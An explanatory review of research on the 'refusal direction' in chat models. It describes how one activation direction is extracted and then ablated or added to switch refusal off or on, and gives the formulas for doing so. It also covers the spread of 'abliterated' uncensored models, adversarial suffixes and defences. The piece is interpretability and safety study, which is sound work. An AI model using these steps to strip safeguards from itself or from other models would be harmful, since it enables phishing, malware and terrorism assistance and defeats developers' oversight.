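# How the "refusal is mediated by a single direction" result held up

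## What did the 2024 paper find, and how?

Developers build chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, in two broad stages. They first train a model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on far fewer examples, to follow instructions but refuse some of them. A fine-tuned model that gets a request for a phishing email will usually refuse with something like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Refusals are the part of safety training that users notice most, but at the start of 2024 researchers still poorly understood what happens inside a model when it produces one.

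Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download and change. They reported that a single direction in each model's internal activity controlled refusal. Erasing the direction made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The team first described the result in an April 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, released a preprint in June and published the paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, at the end of the year.

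### Directions in the residual stream

The models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, with thousands of numbers in most of these models. Each layer computes something from these numbers and adds the result to them. Researchers call the contents of the list for one token at one layer an activation.

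A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and in the same way a list of four thousand numbers marks a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, and one can measure how far any activation extends along it. Researchers found that this distance often tracks something meaningful. Sentiment is a standard example, with activations for glowing film reviews far out one way along a certain direction and those for hostile reviews far out the other way. Researchers had found many such directions before 2024 and had already used some of them to push models towards or away from a behaviour, which later led to a dispute over credit for the refusal work.

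### The search for a circuit

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso did not set out to find a direction. They wanted the refusal circuit, the particular components that carry information from a harmful request to a refusal. Their December 2023 write-up, *Refusal mechanisms*, covers experiments on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, a chat model from Meta. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training fixes.)

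The researchers wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions on one template, "Tell me how to make a ...", so that asking for a bomb and asking for a pie differed only in the object. Using a technique called activation patching, they ran the model on a harmful instruction and saved its activations, then ran it on a harmless one and replaced a chosen activation with the saved one. If the model now refused to explain how to make a pie, that activation was enough to cause refusal. To measure refusal quickly, they checked how strongly the model favoured "Sorry" over "Sure" as its first word.

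Six attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, stood out. Patching all six made the model hedge oddly, offering to help with the pie but warning against illegal ingredients. Doubling the heads' contribution made it refuse outright. But when Arditi and Obeso switched off the six heads on a harmful prompt, or replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from a harmless prompt, the model still refused firmly. So the heads could trigger refusal, but the model had other ways to produce it.

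The same write-up contains an early version of the later paper's idea. For each of the six heads, Arditi and Obeso subtracted its average output on harmless prompts from its average output on harmful ones. The six vectors were similar, so the researchers averaged them into a single "refusal direction". Adding it made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie.

By April 2024 the project had moved to the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme under Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and the team had largely given up on the refusal circuit. In that month's post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they wrote that they had found its "rough outlines" but had struggled to learn much from them. They suggested in a footnote that there may have been little new circuitry to find, because refusal comes from fine-tuning, which seems to change a model's weights only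 slightly and nudge activations towards certain regions without creating new circuits.

The researchers hypothesized that many different harmful requests activate the same internal feature, and that this feature triggers refusal. If so, erasing the feature should prevent refusal, and injecting it should cause refusal.

### How the method works

The team took 128 harmful instructions from existing research datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They ran each model on all of them and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the fixed tokens after the instruction that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These tokens are a sensible place to look for a decision about whether to refuse, because the model has processed the whole request by then but has not begun its reply.

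Then they averaged and subtracted:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This difference-in-means vector captures the average difference between the two sets of prompts, because whatever they have in common cancels out. The calculation gives one candidate for each layer and token position. The team tested the candidates on separate validation prompts, looking for one that reduced refusals of harmful requests when erased, produced refusals of harmless requests when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour very little. The candidate they chose is the model's refusal direction.

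In the April version, the team chose the vector only for its ability to stop refusals. It could also cause them, which was a real test of the hypothesis because the team had not selected for this.

The two interventions need one more symbol. Write r̂ for the vector r shrunk or stretched to length one. Then r̂·x, the dot product, measures how far an activation x extends along the direction. Directional ablation removes exactly that much:

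x' = x − (r̂·x)r̂

Arditi and colleagues applied this at every layer and every token, so that the model could never represent anything along the direction. The opposite intervention is simpler:

x' = x + r

They added r at every token, but only at the layer it came from. They called this activation addition. It is a form of steering, the general term for pushing a model along a direction while it runs.

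As a toy example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. Harmful prompts average (4,1) and harmless prompts average (0,1), so r = (4,0) and r̂ = (1,0). Ablation turns a harmful prompt's activation of (5,2) into (0,2) by removing its component along r̂. The second number, which stands for everything else the model has represented about the request, doesn't change. Adding r to a harmless prompt's activation of (0,3) gives (4,3), whose first number matches the average for harmful prompts.

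The real models' behaviour fits this picture. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list five books on machine learning because doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful". It had clearly identified the subject as machine learning, but treated it as dangerous.

### Why erase when one could subtract?

If adding r causes refusal, subtracting r should help prevent it, but in the toy model subtraction changes the harmless prompt more than ablation does. Subtraction moves that prompt from (0,3) to (−4,3), where no ordinary prompt sits, while ablation leaves it unchanged. Subtraction also leaves a little of the signal in the harmful prompt, which moves from (5,2) to (1,2).

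Real activations have roughly this layout, with harmless prompts near zero on the refusal direction and harmful ones well out on the positive side. Arditi, while unsure it was right, offered a rough mental model of this in the discussion of the April post. In this model, some features, such as sentiment, run along a scale and can be steered both ways, while others are closer to on or off, and setting them to zero turns them off.

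Ablation's advantage over subtraction is that it disturbs less of the model's other behavior. In April, Arditi said that informal attempts at subtraction had not reliably stopped refusals while keeping the text coherent. In the later paper's proper comparison, subtraction stopped refusals about as well as ablation did, but it made the models worse at predicting harmless text.

Even that relies on harmless prompts having activations near zero along the refusal direction, which isn't true in every model. If harmless prompts in the toy model averaged (3,1), ablation would move them an average of three units from where they belonged. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, found models in which ablation alone produced incoherent output. They instead measured from a reference point other than zero (hence "affine") and then added back a chosen amount of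 the direction. With that correction, they controlled refusal in ten models, including Llama-3 70B.

### What the tests showed

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For the first test, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark whose ten categories include fraud, malware, harassment and physical harm. The models refused nearly all of them without intervention, but when the team ablated the direction, refusals fell steeply and the models produced unsafe answers. For the second test, the team added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, which they then began to refuse.

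These statements rest on two automatic scores, and neither is very good. The refusal score checks a reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant". It misses refusals in unusual words and wrongly counts replies that apologise and then comply. The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that labels a reply safe or unsafe. It labels nonsense as safe. Arditi's example was a broken model that outputs "turtle turtle turtle", which isn't a refusal but scores as safe because it contains nothing harmful.

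If ablation had merely broken the models, the refusal score would have dropped while the safety score stayed high. Both dropped, so the models were giving answers with recognisably harmful content. Llama Guard 2 does make mistakes. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), it agreed with the majority vote of three expert annotators 87.7% of the time, compared with more than 90% for GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B. Errors on about one reply in eight can't produce a swing from near-total refusal to widespread compliance, but they could easily produce a gap of a few points between two models, so gaps of that size don't mean much.

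The April post also included a plot of the activations along their axes of greatest variation. Harmful and harmless prompts separated cleanly along the first axis but not the second, and beyond a certain layer the first axis matched the difference-in-means vector. The team called this strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional. That seems too generous, because two groups of prompts picked to differ in one respect will often separate along one axis, and the plot can't show whether the model uses that axis. The interventions can show this, so the argument rests on them.

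The team's work on adversarial suffixes provides better support. These suffixes are strings of apparent gibberish, found by automated search, that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction at each token. It was strongly present over the words of the harmful request, with or without the suffix, because these models read left to right and a suffix can't affect the words before it. At the closing markers, just before the reply begins, the suffix largely suppressed the direction, while a random string of the same length suppressed it much less. The attack was developed without using the refusal direction, yet it appears to work by stopping that direction from reaching the point where the reply starts. The detailed analysis covered one suffix on one model, so this evidence is only suggestive.

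### Side effects

Arditi and colleagues also showed that editing a model's weights can make the ablation permanent without retraining. They gave the edited models standard tests of ability to see what else had changed.

The edit barely changed scores on most benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic and professional knowledge, Llama-3 70B scored 79.9 before the edit and 79.8 after it. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The same model's score fell from 61.8 to 59.5, and other edited models also scored lower. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models learn to refuse, so the drop may reflect the loss of refusal more than a loss of knowledge. Either way, the edit removed something besides the refusals it targeted. Benchmarks like these would also miss subtler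 damage to a long conversation, and the team acknowledged that every measure of coherence they used had flaws.

### The system prompt problem

The HarmBench results fit the paper's title least well. HarmBench is another set of harmful requests, with its own classifier for judging the answers. Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on it with and without a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. The figures are the percentage of harmful requests on which the edit succeeded.

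| Edited model | Default system prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The system prompt made little difference for Qwen, and in two of the three sizes the edit worked slightly better with it. It made a large difference for Llama-2. With its usual system prompt, the largest Llama-2 model still withheld harmful content on more than 95% of requests, even after the edit removed the refusal direction from its weights.

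The wording of the prompts may explain some of this gap, since Llama-2's default prompt is largely about safety and Qwen's is short and generic.

Whatever their cause, the Llama-2 figures limit what "mediated by a single direction" can mean. If every refusal depended on the direction, erasing it would have stopped Llama-2's refusals with or without a system prompt. It did not, so Llama-2 must have another route to refusal that written instructions can open. The December experiments had similarly shown that the six attention heads were one route among several. The paper's main tests are good evidence that the direction controls the refusals these models produce by default, but they don't show that it controls every refusal a model can produce.

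### The limits the team set

Arditi and colleagues described their work as an existence proof that each model they studied has a direction that mediates refusal. Their extraction method relied on rules of thumb, and they thought it was probably not the best one. A better method might find a cleaner vector. They also did not explain how a model computes the direction from the words of a request, or how the direction then produces the words of a refusal. These were the original questions of the circuit project.

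They also didn't claim to know what the direction represents. In April they wrote that "refusal direction" was a convenient label, and that the vector might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing a human could name. The method makes this hard to settle because the models refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones. The difference between the two averages could therefore reflect the judgement that a request is harmful, the decision to refuse it, or a blend of the two. In December 2023, Arditi and Obeso had called the signal in Llama-2 a harmfulness feature. The team later found evidence consistent with that reading: the direction is already present in base models, which have had no chat fine-tuning. This would make sense if fine-tuning had linked refusal to a representation of harm that the model had already learned from text.

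The evidence also covers a narrow kind of refusal. All the harmful prompts asked for dangerous or abusive content, but models also decline because they lack an ability or because a question is too vague. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports distinct directions for these different kinds of refusal. The 2024 team also did not claim that their result would hold for models they had not tested, especially larger models, leading companies' proprietary models, or future models that might be trained to refuse in some other way.

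## Does refusal really depend on a single direction?

The claim that a single direction mediates refusal can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, so that erasing or adding it changes whether the model refuses. It can also mean that no other direction would have the same effect, or that the model represents refusal along one axis, so that refusals differ only in strength.

The 2024 experiments tested whether one direction is enough to control refusal, using one family of candidate vectors and one kind of refusal. Most later work addresses whether that direction is unique or whether refusal lies along a single axis. Evidence against either of these claims can be compatible with the original finding.

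### Searching for other directions

Arditi's team computed its direction from averages. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step, without changing the model's weights. They wanted ablating the vector to make the model answer harmful prompts, and adding it to make the model refuse harmless ones. The objective also penalised any change that ablation made to the model's answers to harmless prompts.

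They tried this on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The optimised directions stopped refusals about as well as the difference-in-means direction when ablated, and better on average when subtracted. Ablating them also lowered TruthfulQA scores less. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 without any intervention, 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction ablated and 56.7 with the optimised one ablated. Across seven models, the optimised directions reduced the drop by 40% on average. So part of the TruthfulQA loss in the 2024 paper probably came from an imprecise vector rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

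Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. Suppose two perpendicular directions each control refusal. Mixing them in any non-negative amounts gives a direction in the quarter-circle between them. If every such mixture also controls refusal, the region is a two-dimensional concept cone. Three perpendicular directions would span a cone shaped like the corner of a room. The team tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random, and they reported cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

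Five dimensions is a high estimate. As the team added dimensions to the cone, more of the sampled directions worked badly, especially in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of trying several directions from a cone levelled off at four dimensions. But even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions that control refusal, so the difference-in-means direction is not unique.

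It is harder to tell whether these directions act through different mechanisms. Two perpendicular directions can each be at 45 degrees to the original one. If an activation lies along the original direction, ablating either of the two halves its component along the original, which may be enough to stop a refusal. Some directions in a cone could therefore work only because they overlap with the original direction.

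### Perpendicular directions can still interact

One way to rule this out is to require a new direction r to be perpendicular to the original direction v. If both have length one, ablating v from an activation x then leaves its extent along r untouched:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x − (v·x)(r·v) = r·x

Because r·v is zero, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged at the point of ablation. But later layers work from the altered activation. If one of them writes r only when it detects v, ablating v stops it from writing r, even though the two directions are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in practice, with ablation of either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakening the other in later layers.

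They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. They measured expression as the cosine similarity between a direction and the model's activations (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). They then searched for directions with a penalty on any change in expression, and found several that were nearly independent of the original and of each other.

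Each direction was weaker than the last, but in Gemma 2 2B, each one added to the ablation stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more together stopped more than ablating the original direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce this gain. This is the best evidence that refusal of harmful requests depends on more than one direction, although the test of combined directions covered only one small model.

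A further weakness is that the team optimised all its directions on the same target answers, which it had generated by ablating or adding the original direction. The team acknowledged that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Optimisation can also find vectors that disrupt refusal but normally contribute little to it. To test for this, the team built adversarial suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions. These made the model comply 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. Since input text can also suppress the direction, it is less likely to be just an artefact of the search.

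None of this contradicts the claim that one direction is enough to mediate refusal. Needing four independent directions to outperform the original suggests that the original was already effective.

### Judging harm and refusing

The 2024 paper left open whether its direction represented harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent the two separately and at different tokens.

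They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes fixed closing tokens after the instruction. To separate harm from refusal, they looked at harmful instructions the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the instruction, activations for accepted harmful instructions were closer to those for other harmful instructions. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for accepted harmless instructions. Refused harmless instructions showed the reverse pattern. The earlier position therefore seems to track harm, and the later one refusal.

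Zhao and colleagues took a difference in means at each position to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't show that the two directions did different things.

The team got round this by asking the model whether a request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognises harm now has to answer with a word of agreement. The slides for the paper give these examples:

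| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The cake example alone would be ambiguous, because "No" is both the right answer and a word of refusal. In the bomb example, if the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful, adding it should have left the answer at "Certainly". The answer became "No", so the direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal however harmful it judges the request to be. In a LessWrong discussion of the work, though, the team said that a model steered this way may instead ignore the question and decline to answer.

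Arditi's team took its direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt, so the direction is probably closer to a decision to refuse than to a judgement of harm. When the steered Gemma 7B described a list of machine-learning books as "potentially harmful", the description may have been a rationale for a refusal that was already determined.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model's internal harm signal still marked the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed that harm signal. On Qwen2, a detector based on the harm signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a similar gap across languages. When a harmful request was translated, the harm signal was often present, but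 the signal along the refusal direction was too weak for the model to refuse.

However, the harmfulness direction may partly reflect how prompts end. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a 2026 study of 75 training runs, found that the identity of the instruction's last token explained the readings along such a direction in 71 runs. If harmful and harmless prompts tend to end differently, for example in their punctuation, a direction taken at that token can pick up the ending. That would be an odd explanation for the cake and bomb answers, but it weakens evidence based only on readings.

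### Eleven kinds of refusal

All of this work concerns harmful requests, or harmless ones that a model mistakes for them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of refusal. Its 11 categories include crime, hate speech, unqualified professional advice, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and requests that are incomplete, need abilities the model lacks, or treat it as a person. The team computed a difference-in-means direction for each category in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, using 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 that didn't.

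In Gemma, the refusal directions for two different categories of prompts typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were much closer, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous were almost perpendicular. Fresh samples of prompts from the same category usually gave directions with a similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain the differences between categories.

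When two directions have a cosine of 0.5, ablating one leaves most of the other. Let u and v be two such directions, each of length one. Removing u from v leaves v − 0.5u, whose length is √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87% of v's length. Even at a cosine of 0.92, about 40% would remain.

Steering differs from ablation because its strength can be increased. Adding u moves an activation half as far along v as adding the same amount of v, but adding twice as much u makes up the difference. Ablation can't compensate this way because it can't remove more than all of u. This would explain why steering can make the 11 directions look interchangeable while ablation does not.

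At the strengths the team chose, steering along almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or harmless. Joad and colleagues describe this as a shared "control knob". But once a model refuses everything, its refusal rate can't distinguish the directions. At about a third of the strength chosen for Gemma, over-refusal ranged from 38% for some directions to 82% for the one based on professional advice. The reasons Gemma gave for refusing also differed. It always cited its own limitations when steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, and always cited harm or ethics when steered along the one for general safety.

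The ablation results look like bad news for the 2024 paper at first. In the main text, the direction from general safety prompts turned only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals into non-refusals, on a pool of prompts from all 11 categories. A direction described as an even mix of the categories managed 69.5% to 87.1%. The appendices do not support that description, as their more detailed figures show (all are percentages of refusals removed):

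| Prompts behind the direction | Refusals tested | Qwen 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety category | All | 12.5 | 1.8 | 14.1 |
| Curated safety prompts | All | 87.1 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| Curated safety prompts | Safety and content policy | 92.4 | 95.7 | 64.5 |
| Curated safety prompts | Inability and unclear requests | 75.7 | 25.0 | 53.3 |
| Even mix of 11 categories, mean of five samples | All | 35.0 | 45.8 | 37.9 |
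| Short questions with crisp refusals, best of five samples | All | 63.4 | 81.1 | 69.5 |

The 87.1% for Qwen comes from a direction built only from safety prompts. The 81.1% and 69.5% come from the best of five samples of short questions that the models had clearly refused. An even mix of categories averaged between 35% and 46%, so the evidence that mixing categories reveals a common refusal direction is much weaker than it appears in the main text.

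The curated safety direction, by contrast, fits the 2024 result well. It removed more than 92% of safety and content-policy refusals in Qwen and Gemma, though only 65% in Llama. In a separate test in the appendices, Gemma with one safety-derived direction ablated still refused at most 15% of prompts in any safety-related category, but 34% to 45% in the categories for inability and unclear requests. One direction can therefore control most refusals of dangerous content without controlling every type of refusal.

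The gap between the table's first two rows is unexplained. Both directions came from safety prompts in the same dataset, yet one removed 12.5% of Qwen's refusals and the other 87.1%. Joad and colleagues used one fixed layer and position for each model, whereas the 2024 team tried many and kept the best. That may have made some directions less effective, but the curated one worked at the same layer and position. Whatever the cause, a failed ablation with one vector is poor evidence that no single vector would work.

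To see what the directions had in common, the team used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, they looked for features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A core of features appeared in all 11 categories, and others were tied to particular subjects or styles, such as legal disclaimers. Adding an average of just ten refusal features again raised both refusal and over-refusal. The size of the core is unclear because the reported number of features shared by all 11 categories is larger than the number shared by some pairs of categories, which is impossible.

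*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found differences between kinds of refusal. In six models, activations for questions refused for lack of knowledge and requests refused for safety were less alike than activations for matched prompts that didn't call for refusal. The single-direction claim therefore describes refusals of dangerous content fairly well, but not refusal in general.

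### How the direction arises

Arditi and colleagues suggested that many kinds of harm feed into one refusal signal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short project on Gemma 2 2B, supports this. The researchers calculated which changes to an early layer would most increase activation along the refusal direction in a later layer, then used sparse autoencoders to find features that matched those changes.

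They tried three harmless prompts that the model normally answers. The features included one for scams on a question about getting a client to pay for a service, one for infectious disease on a laboratory experiment with bacteria, and one for sexual content on a request about hugging. Adding any of these features made the model refuse, usually for a reason that matched the feature. With the scam feature added, for instance, it refused to explain how to scam people. Because the test used only three hand-written prompts and an arbitrarily chosen early layer, it gives only a sketch of how the signal arises.

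*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested how much of a model's moral knowledge affects whether it refuses, by swapping parts of OLMo-3's activations between matched requests. Swapping more of the moral content kept shifting the model's judgements of right and wrong further, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. Roughly three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral content. Llama 3.1 seemed to draw on broader moral content when refusing, so the finding may not apply to models in general.

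The evidence on whether base models already have the direction is mixed. Joad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Connor Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse a substantial number of harmful requests and that refusal directions from chat models transfer to them. In OLMo-3, however, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the base model's closest equivalent and the finished model's refusal direction. This similarity is above the roughly 0.07 that chance would allow but far from a match, and it didn't increase over the last stage of pretraining.

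These findings can both be right. If many directions can control refusal, a chat model's direction may work in a base model even if another direction better separates harmful from harmless prompts there. In OLMo-3, though, fine-tuning seems to have created most of the refusal direction, with only a little coming from the base model.

### Newer models

Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the ablation on recent models. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Llama 3.1 8B they fell only from 90% to 47.5%, and the model's score on a forced-choice test of judging right from wrong also dropped from 75% to 60%. The edit was narrower than the one in the 2024 paper, which could explain some of Llama's remaining refusals.

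Reasoning models are a harder case because they write a chain of thought before they answer. Whether they refuse can still change over hundreds of tokens, while a chat model's refusal has to be determined by the time its reply starts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four reasoning models, generating several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers to the same prompt did, so whether the model would refuse was often still undecided when the reasoning began.

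Ablating a refusal direction made all four models comply with more harmful requests, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%, whereas in 2024 ablation had barely lowered scores on most benchmarks.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety policies, fits the single-direction result least well. For this model, even the claim that one direction is enough looks doubtful. Yamaguchi and colleagues got it to comply more often, but Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that removed most refusals and kept the output coherent. A direction from the end of the prompt removed 4% of refusals. One averaged over the chain of thought removed 88%, but only by turning the output into nonsense.

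*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal has its own direction when a harmful request involves using a tool instead of just replying. When the researchers ablated a direction common to both settings by increasing amounts, refusals to use tools stopped first. Refusals in conversation often continued until the model became unusable.

Yamaguchi's and Reblitz-Richardson's replications also only tested models with up to about 20 billion parameters, while Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion in 2024.

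## What happened when people used the result on open-weight models?

Arditi and colleagues showed how to make directional ablation permanent by editing a model's weights. During 2024, hobbyists began applying versions of that edit to popular chat models and sharing the edited models. The practice became known as abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". An abliterated model runs like the original but rarely refuses.

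People were already making "uncensored" models by fine-tuning, often on examples with the refusals taken out. Abliteration needs no further training because it removes a signal that the model already uses to refuse. It therefore takes less compute than fine-tuning, which is why so many people used this result from interpretability research.

### How far it spread

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Nanda counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in the name, three of which had more than 100,000 downloads each. By the time of NPR's report, abliterated models outnumbered those stripped of safeguards in other ways, and new software let people with no expertise make the edit. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging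 Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 for July 2026, but that figure includes models tagged "uncensored", so it doesn't show growth since May.

The largest study of these models, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), covers every kind of modification. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for keywords such as "uncensored" and "abliterated" and found 8,608 repositories with a total of 43 million downloads, about as many downloads as one popular unmodified model had. Five accounts supplied 61% of the downloads. Nearly half the repositories held compressed copies, so there were fewer than 8,608 distinct models.

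Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% on average and the modified ones with 80.0%. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, while compliance with prompts asking for biased content rose least. Some of the 20 models combined abliteration with fine-tuning or with parts of other models, so the 80% can't be attributed to abliteration alone.

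In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot benchmark of how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, each to a single request with no follow-up. Two of the models were community-made versions without safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, only 57% of replies were full refusals, and about a third gave meaningful help. Models with their safeguards intact often helped too, so removing the safeguards increases compliance by less than the 100% figure suggests.

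Some people now sell access to stripped models, so customers avoid the cost of running one. 商傳媒 reported in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) that a start-up released a stripped version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, at the end of August 2026. The company markets it for security testing and still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

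### What else the edit changes

Abliteration is usually said to remove refusal and leave everything else alone. The 2024 benchmark scores mostly supported this, except on TruthfulQA, and later tests of general knowledge also support it. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Ablating the refusal direction changed five of the scores by less than a point. The sixth model, Qwen3 32B, lost 2.1 points, while ablating a random direction left its score almost unchanged. The loss may be real, but it amounts to only 21 of the 1,000 questions sampled.

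*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) also reports a loss on TruthfulQA. Abliteration lowered the model's score by 7.1 points on that test and by at most one point on three others. The researchers had a legitimate reason to use abliteration, because chat models tend to soften or omit details of crimes when they summarise court documents. Automated judges flagged 12.3% of the original model's summaries as sanitised, compared with 3.7% after abliteration.

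The effect on mathematics is less predictable. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, measured scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Two methods lowered scores by an average of 0.13 and 0.28 percentage points across three models, which is well within the test's margin of error. But individual results ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, which took one model from about 71% to 52%.

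MMLU would be a poor test for this kind of damage because the model only has to pick a letter. A word problem takes several steps, and an error in one can spoil the rest. The losses that Yamaguchi and colleagues found in reasoning models, which work through much longer chains of steps, fit the same explanation. "Minimal damage" fairly describes what happens to stored knowledge in most models, but it doesn't reliably indicate whether a particular abliterated model can still reason.

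Ordinary benchmarks also can't detect a change in a model's inclinations. To look for one, Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had models predict each week whether 60 Warsaw-listed stocks would rise or fall, over 18 weeks and always from the same briefing material. A stock's direction over one week is close to random, so a consistent difference between a model's predictions and those of its abliterated version reflects disposition rather than skill. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

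Across 21,600 decisions, the abliterated version of Gemma 4 bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen3 did so 7.4 points more often. Both abliterated models used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.11 in Qwen and fell by only 0.008 in Gemma.

It isn't clear that losing refusal caused this. Fafuła compared each of the two models with a single abliterated version, and both versions came from the same uploader. He also had no control, such as a random edit of similar size. The shift could come from disturbing the weights at all, or from that uploader's method. He had to discard his first Gemma run because the downloaded version came with an outdated formatting file that garbled the prompt. People who download these models get the optimism whatever its cause, and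 may also get the faulty file.

### Making refusal harder to remove

A company that runs its own model can filter requests and ban users, while a developer that releases the weights can guard against misuse only before release and must assume that attackers will then edit the model however they like.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that abliteration works so well because models learn short, near-identical refusals, which leave a concentrated trace in the activations. They fine-tuned three models to refuse at length instead. Each training reply to a harmful prompt gave a neutral overview of the topic, then a refusal, then an ethical reason for it. The team abliterated both the ordinary and the retrained models and measured refusal on 550 harmful questions (all figures are percentages, before and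 after abliteration):

| Model | Refusal, ordinary training | Refusal, longer refusals | MMLU, longer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

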